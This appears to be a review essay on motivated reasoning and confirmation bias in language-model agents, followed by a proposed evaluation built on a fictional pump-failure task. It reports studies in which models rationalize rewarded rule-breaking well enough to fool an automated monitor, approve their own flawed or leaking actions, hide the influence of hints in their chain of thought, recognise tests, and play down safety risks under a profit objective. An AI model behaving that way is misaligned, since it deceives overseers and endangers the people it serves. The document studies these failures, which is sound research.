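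The damage was greater on questions that require looking up a chain of facts. When a correction had made a stored intermediate answer wrong, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 55.3% of 38 questions correctly, compared with 92.1% when it had never stored an intermediate answer. When the correction left the intermediate answer valid, storing it did no harm. Nothing marked the outdated answer as depending on the corrected fact, so the agent may not have been defending its conclusion.

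The table shows which failures each test can identify.

| Test | What the memory holds | Correction not retrieved | Both retrieved, old version wins | Old conclusion remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | User's beliefs and preferences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ding and Wu | Facts and preferences from conversations | Yes, by supplying the right evidence | Partly | No |
| Mao and colleagues | User's claim, in the agent's words | No | No | No |
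| Chao and colleagues | User's circumstances | Yes, for one memory system | Yes, for one memory system | No |
| Chae and colleagues | Agent's own conclusion | No | No, because the new fact replaces the old | Yes |

Deleting every conclusion that depended on a corrected fact would also be a mistake. If the agent also had a reliable log entry pointing to the payment service, its conclusion might still hold without the monitor reading. In the main experiment by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the stored conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong after the correction.

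Models often drop conclusions that they should keep, which is the opposite of belief perseverance. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this within a single conversation, without a memory store. Ten open models had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models changed their answer correctly in 93.1% of cases. When the original candidate also had the highest score, they kept the right answer in only 46.7% of cases, or 74.5% if they reasoned briefly first.

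Keeping a record of what each conclusion depends on may help with both mistakes. In *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026), models read long case files and work out which conclusions no longer hold when a piece of evidence proves invalid, and which have independent support. The best result on these questions was 18.2% correct when models read the files as prose, and 81.8% when they had an explicit map of how the evidence and conclusions were connected. Some of that gain came from the format, since replacing prose with structured data raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points across the benchmark even when the evidence was the same.

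## Do models reason toward a conclusion they have a motive to reach?

Motivated reasoning, as Kunda described it in people, requires a goal that the conclusion serves. An agent can lose a correction in its memory, or fail to work out what an exception implies, without having such a goal. Researchers have looked for such goals in the identity or objective a prompt assigns to a model, in preferences instilled by training, and in any interest a model may have in its own work being judged well.

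A goal can also change what an agent does without changing how it weighs evidence. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a factory shift is dangerous. If missing a danger is five times as bad as having to investigate, the agent should recommend an investigation whenever the chance is above 20%. If its instructions then make it treat investigating as twice as bad as before, the threshold rises to 40%. The agent stops recommending an investigation, even though it still thinks the chance of danger is 30%. The goal would have affected how it weighed the evidence only if it had changed that estimate.

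### Partisan models

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reran four political experiments on ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. The original experiments, published between 2013 and 2016, had 8,558 participants in total and asked about topics such as an energy law, fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts. Some versions encouraged people to be accurate, for example by telling them they would have to justify their opinion. Others encouraged people to side with their party, for example by telling them they would have to justify their party affiliation. In the energy law experiment, people encouraged to side with their party moved toward its position, while the accuracy instruction made no difference.

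The models did not reproduce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues measured how closely each model's average opinions followed people's across the versions, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o mini had the highest score, 0.53 on the energy law, but scored −0.26 on the experiment about oil drilling and immigration. Many models also declined to give an opinion, and only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered often enough to be compared with people on all four experiments.

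It would have been surprising if the models had matched people, because an instruction to justify one's party affiliation gives a motive only to someone who has a party, and the main experiments didn't assign the models one. The result suggests that these cues don't work on a model without an identity, but not that models can't have motives. The correlation also measures only similarity to people, so a model that distorted evidence to suit a goal, but in a different way than people do, could still score near zero.

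Saloni Dash and colleagues did assign identities in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025). They gave models traits such as a political affiliation or a gender and found biases like those of people with a stake in the answer. Both results could hold if a model needs an identity before such cues work. But in one experiment, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, Pate and colleagues also gave some models the participants' demographic profiles and still did not find the human pattern, so a persona is not always enough.

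It is also unclear whether a persona gives a model a motive. Telling a model to answer as a committed partisan is, in effect, asking it what such a person would say. If that person would misread a table about gun control, a model that misreads it is following its instructions.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes this distinction less sharp. It models a participant in a well-known experiment on gun control data, who begins by thinking about their political identity, notes that they ought to calculate the ratios, and then finds reasons to dismiss the numbers. The theory treats these thoughts as pattern completion, steered by an unstated norm of the person's social group. If that is right, people with a motive are also completing a learned pattern. A model that plays a partisan still differs in practice from one whose judgement has changed, because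 the first should be able to say what the table really shows when asked, even after answering in character.

### An instruction to maximize profit

An assistant's objective is a better candidate for a motive, because the model is instructed to serve it rather than to impersonate someone. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document with an ambiguous warning and a manager's reassuring explanation. In one document, near-accidents were several times as frequent on the third shift as on the others, and the manager attributed this to that shift's strong reporting culture. Some prompts added a primary objective of maximizing profitability and a warning against both needless alarms and missed risks.

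With this objective, the share of replies that accepted the reassurance and raised no concern rose by 6.8 percentage points. Models recommended telling the board in 60.5% of runs, down from 74.4%. They also rated the risks as less severe, and "low" ratings became more common than the 0.3% seen without the objective. The effect varied a lot between models. The share accepting the reassurance without concern shifted by more than 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but barely shifted for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model.

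So argues that the severity ratings rule out a mere change in willingness to act, since the models read identical documents and described the danger differently. No other experiment in this area comes as close to showing that a goal changes how models weigh evidence. However, the prompt didn't define severity, and So acknowledges that a model with a profit objective could reasonably take it to mean severity for the business. He therefore relies mainly on the recommendations to tell the board. These are less useful for studying how models weigh evidence, because a recommendation can change when only the threshold for telling the board has moved. This may have happened with the document about the third shift. Recommendations to tell the board fell by 10.5 points, but the share of replies that simply accepted the manager's explanation rose by only 1.0. Asking for the probability that the third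 shift was really more dangerous would have distinguished a change in the threshold from a change in how the models weighed the evidence.

In a follow-up on four of the models, So also replaced the profit objective with others. The table shows how much each new objective changed the share of replies that accepted the reassurance.

| Objective | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Maximize efficiency | +9.7 |
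| Maximize growth | +9.7 |
| Maximize profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

He concludes that the direction of the objective matters, because the objectives that serve profit had an effect and the safety objective had none. But "reasonable diligence" isn't obviously a profit motive, and its effect was statistically indistinguishable from the profit objective's. Perhaps any instruction to exercise business judgement makes models slower to raise an alarm. If objectives pull judgement in their own direction, the safety objective should also have made the models more cautious. It may have had no effect because they were already about as cautious as it required.

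The models acknowledged the risks in more than 99% of their chains of thought, with or without the objective. With the objective, however, the share of chains that used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, while the share that used them to support telling the board fell from 56.0% to 46.1%. In a small preliminary test, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned at greater length, which should not have happened if the reasoning served mainly to produce excuses.

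### A preference instilled by training

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, created a motive by training versions of Llama 3 8B with rewards. One version learned to recommend a small payoff now over a larger one later, and another learned the opposite. A third learned to prefer safe options, a fourth learned to prefer risky ones, and a fifth learned to comply with harmful requests. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every question, and the researchers trained it toward the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest. They then added a "constitution" to the prompt, a set of principles that called for the opposite of what the model had learned to do.

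As training went on, the models increasingly did what training had rewarded and interpreted the principles to fit. One that was supposed to favour long-term benefit recommended the immediate payoff, reasoning that it might not need the alternative in a year. Another decided that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness. Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score how motivated the reasoning was from 1 to 5, and the average rose over training in all five settings. Its scores were within one point of a researcher's on 46 of 50 sampled chains of thought. Models trained toward safe options and models trained toward risky ones both showed the effect, so it can't be due to a preference that Llama already had.

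The researchers ran each experiment once. In the four settings where the model chose between options, the main prompt told it to state what it thought was the right answer before working through the principles, so its conclusion was already in the context window when it began to justify it. Models complied more often when a stricter prompt told them to follow the constitution directly, but compliance still usually declined over training.

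This is good evidence that rewarding a behaviour can lead a model to rationalize it. It doesn't show that models discount contrary evidence, because the task contained none. The principle calling for patience was an instruction, which doesn't make any conclusion more or less likely to be true. The models disobeyed it and wrote justifications. A model trained to blame the payment service might misread logs in a similar way, but we can't infer that from a task without logs. The rationalizations also weakened oversight, since a small automated monitor sometimes approved a violation after reading the model's reasoning, even though it had caught the same violation from the answer alone.

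### Judging its own work

Models often prefer their own answers when they act as judges, but a model that writes better answers than other models should prefer them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used problems with known solutions and found that much of the preference in stronger models matched a real difference in quality. Models favoured their own wrong answers mostly on problems they were bad at. This may not be favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognize a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by comparing how a judge votes on its own answers and on another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier work remained statistically significant.

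*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then rated the selections on a seven-point scale, and seven gave their own selections higher average scores. After accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges whose ratings on every criterion mostly fell on two adjacent scores, the researchers found an average preference of 0.003 points for a judge's own selections. But judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when it was described as their own than when it was described as another model's, regardless of which model had made it.

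The effect can be much larger when the format of the conversation implies that the model produced what it is judging. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate their own code and other actions. They showed each action either in the user's message in a new conversation or as the model's own turn. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code with a planted security flaw when it appeared as their own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the new conversation and 0 when it appeared to have just leaked them itself.

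Models also became worse at telling working patches from faulty ones when they rated them in the conversation where they had written them. The chance that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one (the AUC) was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated the patch one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones.

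Simply telling the model who had written the code typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Labels had an effect of similar size on story selections, 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Both findings fit the earlier experiments, where models were more confident in answers placed in their own turn and search agents treated their own notes about the same as another agent's.

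In this case the code was identical and only the format differed, so the judgement itself changed. But the models had no motive to rate the code highly, because they gained nothing from a good rating. As with GPT-4o's essays about Putin, they may just have inferred the assistant's view from the transcript. Khullar and colleagues found that the effect was usually weaker for actions that another model had generated, even in the same format, so the format can't explain all of it. A model may recognize its own work, or just find it familiar. An experiment could introduce a motive by telling some models that a high rating will get the code accepted and others that it will trigger a costly review.

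### What the written reasoning leaves out

Motives might be easy to find if models wrote down what influenced them. Researchers usually test whether they do by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, selecting the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

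Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open models and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. These rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their answers. A model can mention a hint without recognizing that it had any influence, and answers usually leave out much of the reasoning, so this gap doesn't establish Young's conclusion that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it.

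Models also give misleading explanations when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that models sometimes make a mistake in their written steps and still reach the right answer, so they must have corrected it without writing the correction down.

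When a model doesn't mention a hint it used, that doesn't prove the rest of its reasoning is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any explanation in words has to leave things out. They asked Gemma 3 4B the same questions many times, with a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. In sets of 16 responses that followed the hint, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But a 13% chance per response would be enough to reach 89% across 16 independent responses, and a reader normally sees only one. For hints hidden in formatting or data tags, sampling more responses did little to raise the chance of a mention. Their stronger finding is that hints the model never mentioned still affected the answer partly through the written reasoning.

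### Detecting a rationalization from inside the model

Since the text is unreliable, some researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) used probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to match a hint.

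The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with a hint toward each option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the data, or an answer the model had supposedly already given. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept its original answer, and "aligned" if the hint matched its original answer.

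Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated responses from the other two kinds with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. An outside reader has more trouble telling motivated responses from aligned ones, because the final answer matches the hint in both. On that task, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano after it had read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better.

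The design has several good controls. The test questions did not appear in the training data, and the researchers hinted at each option in turn, so the probes couldn't succeed by learning which option was usually hinted. The researchers also removed responses whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert", except where the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer. The comparison with GPT-5 nano is less fair, because the probes learned from many labelled examples while GPT-5 nano had only a description of the task.

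A probe could also predict a switch without detecting a motive. A model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to follow a hint, so a probe that detected uncertainty would predict switches. Similarly, a probe could separate aligned from motivated responses by detecting whether the hint matches what the model would have said without it, since aligned responses are defined by that match.

Following the hint may even be correct. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.40, B 0.30, and C and D 0.15 each. An expert who is right 70% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to name any wrong option, says B. The probability of B should then rise to

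$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.40 \times 0.10 + 2 \times 0.15 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.21}{0.28} = 0.75$$

A model that switches to B without mentioning the expert has explained its answer incompletely, but it has updated on the evidence as it should. Mirtaheri and Belkin would call its reasoning motivated. That term better fits responses to the data-tag hints, although even a tag that marks the correct choice is evidence if the model has no reason to distrust it.

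### Is an early answer a fixed answer?

Other probes suggest that models often have an answer before they start to reason. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, predicted the final answers of five small models on yes-or-no questions. The AUC was at least 0.98 for judging social behaviour and spotting anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether two reasoning models would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.90 before the reasoning began.

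Both teams then altered the models' activations to push them toward a different answer. At the strongest settings, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed between 11% and 79% of the reasoning models' decisions. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B originally explained that it couldn't play music. With its activations altered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Cox and colleagues pushed a model toward calling a sentence about sports plausible, and it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

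In the Messi example, the model misstated a fact to support an answer the researchers had imposed. This shows that models can invent support for a conclusion, but not how often they do so unprompted. The same method rarely changed the answers of a reasoning model that Cox and colleagues also tested. Models also don't always decide before they reason. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model trained to reason about whether to intervene gave little sign of its decision until near the end of its reasoning, when the AUC for predicting that decision rose to 0.976. A version that answered without reasoning had already decided at the start.

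How much a model's written steps affect its answer depends partly on how hard the question is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into one step of a correct chain of thought and had Gemma 2 9B continue from there. The model reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. On easy questions, it could apparently get the answer without relying on the written steps.

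A model can form an answer before it reasons and still change it. When Cox and colleagues deleted the chain of thought, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need it. But when they replaced it with reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, all five models changed more than half of their answers about anachronisms, even though probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly. The early answers in these small models were more like strong first guesses than fixed conclusions.

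## How should an evaluation be designed?

To find out whether an agent treats evidence unfairly, a researcher needs to know how strong the evidence is and have a comparison for each rival explanation. None of the experiments so far used evidence of known strength while separately varying who reached the conclusion and what depended on it. This section proposes an evaluation that would do so, using invented results for the agent.

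### The task

A fictional cooling system has two pumps, north and south. One has failed, and at the start each is equally likely to be the failed one. The agent reads a sensor that correctly identifies the failed pump 70% of the time. Suppose the sensor indicates the north pump, and the agent writes that the north pump has failed. This becomes the agent's held conclusion, and its confidence should be 0.70.

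The agent then gets a reading from a second sensor, which is right 80% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the first sensor's. A reading from this sensor is four times as likely if the pump it names has failed, so its likelihood ratio is 4. If it names the south pump, confidence in the north pump should become

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.20}{0.70 \times 0.20 + 0.30 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.14}{0.38} \approx 0.37$$

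If it names the north pump, confidence should rise to 0.90. With these numbers, a contrary reading should change the agent's answer, so researchers can count revisions as well as measure confidence. Both confidence levels are also well away from 0 and 1, where rounding matters most.

Researchers should score the agent against these probabilities, not on whether it finds the broken pump. The north pump is still at fault 37% of the time after a contrary reading, so even an agent that reasons perfectly will often pick the wrong pump.

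### Four things to vary

The first factor is the source of the conclusion. The researchers let the agent commit to a pump, save the run at that point, and continue it in three versions. In one, the agent's conclusion stays where the agent wrote it. In another, the same words arrive as a message from a different agent. In the third, the researchers delete the conclusion and leave only the first sensor's reading. The researchers have to specify in the prompt that the other agent saw only that reading, because otherwise its opinion would be extra evidence. Using a conclusion that the agent wrote itself also avoids the invented histories that Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked in Xiao and Yu's experiments.

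The second factor is whether the new reading supports or contradicts the conclusion. If nobody has stated a conclusion, the researchers count a reading as contrary when it disagrees with the first sensor.

The third is whether the agent has a stake in the answer. In half the runs, either repair takes ten minutes. In the other half, the agent's instructions are to keep the plant running, and only a fault in the south pump would require a two-day shutdown, so the conclusion it already holds suits its goal. The prompt should state that the length of a repair has no bearing on which pump failed. The researchers also need to check that the prospect of a shutdown affects the agent's choices, for example by letting it choose between two equally good repairs, only one of which requires a shutdown. If it doesn't, finding no effect of the stake would not be evidence about motives.

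The last factor is how the agent gets the reading. The researchers can put it in the prompt, let the agent request it with a tool, or save it in a memory store for a later session. If the agent has to request the reading, it can stop without looking. That would be a mistake if looking carries no penalty, because the second sensor raises the agent's chance of naming the right pump from 70% to 80%. The agent can't know in advance what the sensor will show, so its decision to look can't depend on whether the reading contradicts the conclusion. The decision could still depend on whose conclusion is at risk or on the threat of a shutdown, and either would suggest that the agent avoids evidence.

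### Calculating discounting

In log-odds, either reading should move the agent by ln 4, or 1.39. The shortfall is 1.39 minus the distance the agent actually moves in the right direction. Discounting is then

$$D = \text{shortfall}_{\text{contrary}} - \text{shortfall}_{\text{supporting}}$$

This is a simpler version of the log-odds regression in which all the evidence has the same strength. The table gives results for an invented agent that starts at 0.70 in every condition.

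| Whose conclusion, and what rides on it | Confidence after a contrary reading | Confidence after a supporting reading | Shortfalls | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Nobody's, no stake | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.22 and 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Another agent's, no stake | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.54 and 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Agent's own, no stake | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.74 and 0.24 | 0.50 |
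| Agent's own, shutdown if wrong | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.03 and 0.24 | 0.79 |

The agent's discount on contrary readings, *D*, is 0.50 when the conclusion is its own and 0.30 when another agent wrote the same words, so ownership accounts for only 0.20. Most of the remaining 0.30 comes from having any stated conclusion in view. Adding a motive, the threat of a shutdown, raises *D* by another 0.29. To confirm that the motive causes this increase, the researchers would attach the shutdown to the north pump instead, which should make the agent too quick to abandon its conclusion.

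To measure the agent's confidence before the second reading, the researchers should question separate copies of the saved run and then discard those copies. Asking the agent itself would make it state a conclusion, which would spoil the condition where no one has stated a conclusion. The researchers should also include a broken sensor that is right only half the time. If the agent's log-odds rise by 0.10 after a worthless reading, it grows more confident whenever it reconsiders, and this alone would add 0.20 to *D*.

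### What to record

As in the search experiments, a final answer wouldn't show where the evidence was lost. The researchers should record whether the agent requested the reading or the memory system returned it, and whether the sensor's reliability came with it. They should then ask a separate copy of the agent which pump the reading points to. The agent gives a probability and chooses a repair. It may also ask to repeat the measurement, like the students who retested their saliva after bad news. Some extra repeats after a contrary reading are sensible, because an ideal observer is less certain after a contrary reading (63% sure of the south pump) than after a supporting one (90% sure of the north). They would suggest defensiveness only if they were more common when the reading contradicted the agent's own conclusion than when it contradicted another agent's.

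| Explanation | Shortfalls | Changing whose conclusion it is | Adding a stake | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | Equal for both kinds of reading | No effect | No effect | The agent mentions and understands the reading |
| Inattention | Equal for both | No effect | No effect | The agent never mentions the reading, but copies asked about it get it right |
| Lack of ability | Either pattern | No effect | No effect | A fresh copy given all the figures at once also gets the probability wrong |
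| Confirmation bias | Larger for contrary readings | Same for the agent's own and another's, smaller when nobody has one | No effect | The agent looks for reasons to doubt only contrary readings |
| Defence of its own conclusion | Larger for contrary readings | Largest for its own | Not required | The agent asks for more repeats when its own conclusion is at risk |
| Motive | Larger for readings that hurt the goal | Not required | Large effect | The effect reverses when the other pump's failure suits the goal |
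| Deference to the user | Equal, while the user has no opinion | No effect | No effect | In extra runs, the agent follows the user to either pump |
| Justified trust in prior knowledge | None, measured from the agent's own starting confidence | No effect | No effect | The agent starts above 0.70 and has a good reason |

An agent that never read anything would always keep its conclusion and look stubborn, but its *D* would be zero. The last explanation should be rare here because nobody has prior knowledge of these pumps. More than one explanation could be true of the same agent, and their patterns would then add together.

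### How many runs?

Suppose the agent changes its answer after 70% of contrary readings when the conclusion is another agent's and 60% when it is its own. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.60 \times 0.40)}{(0.70 - 0.60)^2} \approx 353$$

runs in each arm. The four factors make 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations, but each one doesn't need 353 runs. With 60 runs per combination, or 2,160 per model, there are 360 contrary readings for the agent's own conclusion and 360 for another agent's, averaged over stakes and ways of arriving.

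Comparing two values of *D* takes more runs because it involves four averages. If the shortfalls have a standard deviation of 1, detecting the ownership effect of 0.20 in the table takes about 780 runs in each of the four groups. That is about 130 runs per combination, or 4,700 in total. A pilot study would show whether a standard deviation of 1 is a reasonable guess.

Showing that ownership makes no difference would be harder still. Xiao and Yu call an effect negligible only if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within five percentage points of zero. With revision rates near 65%, meeting that criterion would take about 1,560 separate runs per arm. They met it with 200 pairs in many comparisons because most of their models almost always behaved the same way in both conditions. Continuing both versions from the same saved run, as proposed here, would also reduce the number needed.

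These calculations assume that runs are independent. If the researchers ran 35 scenarios ten times each and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.2, the 350 runs would provide only as much information as 125 independent runs. Generating several hundred scenarios, with different machines and faults, is therefore better than repeating a few.

### Would the agent know it was a test?

A prompt in which a sensor is right exactly 80% of the time reads like an exam question. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of three developers' families. Models may make this distinction without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple probes, like those that predict a model's final answer,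 and found the distinction in the internal activity of all six models tested, with an AUC above 0.7.

A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews this research and cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as when they didn't. But it describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

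If agents recognize that they are being tested equally often in every arm, this can't create an ownership effect, though it could hide one if agents are more careful during tests. The problem is more serious if one arm looks more like a test than another. For instance, a message that contradicts what an agent has just written might make it suspicious. The researchers should therefore compare suspicion between arms. They could put Li and colleagues' questions to separate copies of the agent after the run, including an indirect one about whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone. They could also search the agent's reasoning using the grading instructions from *Value Leakage* (2026), which count even tentative remarks such as "this might be a test".

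A model may also recognize a famous experiment and produce the result it has read about. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of a line after hearing several others give an obviously wrong answer. When the prompt described this as a routine group task, gpt-oss-120b never went along with the group. When the prompt named the experiment, it went along 83.3% of the time, and in some replies it gave the right answer and then overrode it. With invented symbols in place of lines, it went along 39.2% of the time.

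Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and told the model to be agreeable. On the invented material the rate fell to 3.8%, as we would expect if the model was mostly recalling the original. Bose notes that the invented task was also harder for Llama, which complicates the comparison.

An evaluation should not exclude runs just because the model recognizes the study. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) asked models to identify the experiments they had just taken part in and found that recognition was neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing the human result. A better check is to add one small arm whose prompt says the study is about confirmation bias and another whose prompt names an unrelated bias. If the agent discounts contrary readings only when the prompt mentions confirmation bias, it is probably acting out the expected result.

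### Why asking the model isn't enough

It would be much easier to describe the pumps to a model and ask what it would do. Two existing tools work roughly like this. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) adapts eight classic experiments to measure and adjust four biases in simulated people. The model answers on a five-point scale, and *CoBRA* converts the answers into an index from 0 to 4. One of the two tests for confirmation bias is about which cards to turn over to check a rule, and the other presents articles for and against the claim that the death penalty deters crime.

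These two tests don't seem to measure quite the same thing. When Liu and colleagues increased confirmation bias in four open models, the index rose fairly consistently on the articles test, with average rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.99 for their four methods, but less consistently on the card test, where the correlations were 0.43 to 0.75. Liu and colleagues describe their current measures as self-report and say researchers could add measures of what agents do.

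The paired questions in *CogBias* make its design stronger in one respect, and this proposal borrows the idea. But Huang and colleagues' models have no tools and no earlier work to defend, so neither *CogBias* nor *CoBRA* can show whether an agent looks for a contrary reading or what it does after finding one.

Models' answers to such questions often predict their behaviour poorly. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models how they usually handle everyday tasks, such as whether they search before answering, and compared the replies with what they did. The replies matched the most common behaviour on 50.9% of 23 questions, while random choice would have matched 33.3%. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 24% of the links between models' personality scores and their behaviour were statistically significant, and just over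 half of those ran in the direction expected from people. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but barely affected its sycophancy. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher scores sometimes went with less of the corresponding behaviour.

Sometimes the answers vary too little to predict behavior. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models stated a strong commitment to their rules in every run, but broke those rules under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs.

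*DelegationBench* (2026) measures the gap more precisely. Models first judged whether an agent should go ahead with an action or ask the user, and then faced the same situations with working tools. They chose to ask far less often when they had the tools than when they were only judging. Each model was more likely to act in the situations where it had judged that acting was right, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. But the models that favoured acting in their judgements were, if anything, less likely than other models to act (a correlation of −0.49, which nearly disappeared without two Gemini models). Asking models for their judgements might therefore help researchers choose scenarios, but it is a poor way to rank models.

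One reason for the gap is that a description points the model to what matters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model that is about to be replaced. A question states this directly, whereas a real agent would have to notice it in one email among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. They call their evidence preliminary. The pump task has some of the same weakness, especially when the prompt supplies the reading. Researchers should run the same models on a messier task, such as Gogleva and colleagues' task with simulated organisms, and check whether the models that discount evidence in one also discount it in the other.

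### Grading, refusals and wording

The main results of the pump task are a number and a choice of repair, so a program can read them without another model's judgement. This matters because grading errors make real differences look smaller. If a judge misreads 10% of answers at random, revision rates of 70% and 60% become 66% and 58%, and detecting the difference takes about 570 runs per arm instead of 353. The judge that Song and colleagues chose, the best of four, agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83.5% of labels.

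Judges do much better on simple questions. Xiao and Yu tested seven judges on 330 answers with known grades, and each graded at least 96.7% correctly. A simple program graded only 63.3% correctly because it couldn't recognize a refusal to choose. The software around the judge can fail too. An audit found that some answers had been graded on only their first 2,000 characters, and regrading 342 records in full changed 35 grades. Fixed rules also have trouble with complicated actions. In *DelegationBench*, a rule that required every detail of a tool call to match accepted only 600 of 1,011 calls to the proposed tool. The repair command in the pump task should therefore have a single setting.

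The agent should also be able to say that it can't tell which pump failed. Forcing a choice would hide a large change, such as a drop in the agent's stated probability from 0.70 to 0.50. Forced choices can also be biased by the order of the options. On opinion questions, the three models Huang and colleagues tested picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. The researchers should therefore randomize the order of the pumps and treat the stated probability as the main result.

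Refusals are most harmful when they are more common in one arm. Bose asked gpt-oss-120b to divide points between members of two groups, and it refused 23.8% of the time without a persona and about 2% with one. His software first recorded these refusals as unreadable output because it didn't recognize their curly apostrophes. Refusals removed a larger share of answers from the condition without a persona, so he couldn't fairly compare favouritism between the two conditions.

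Missing answers could also erase the ownership effect. Suppose 5% of runs end without an answer when the agent reviews its own conclusion, and 15% do when it reviews another agent's. Among the remaining runs, the agent revises its own conclusion 60% of the time and the other agent's 70% of the time. The true difference in revision rates could be anywhere from −2.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on what the missing answers would have been. Researchers should report this range and count refusals as a separate outcome.

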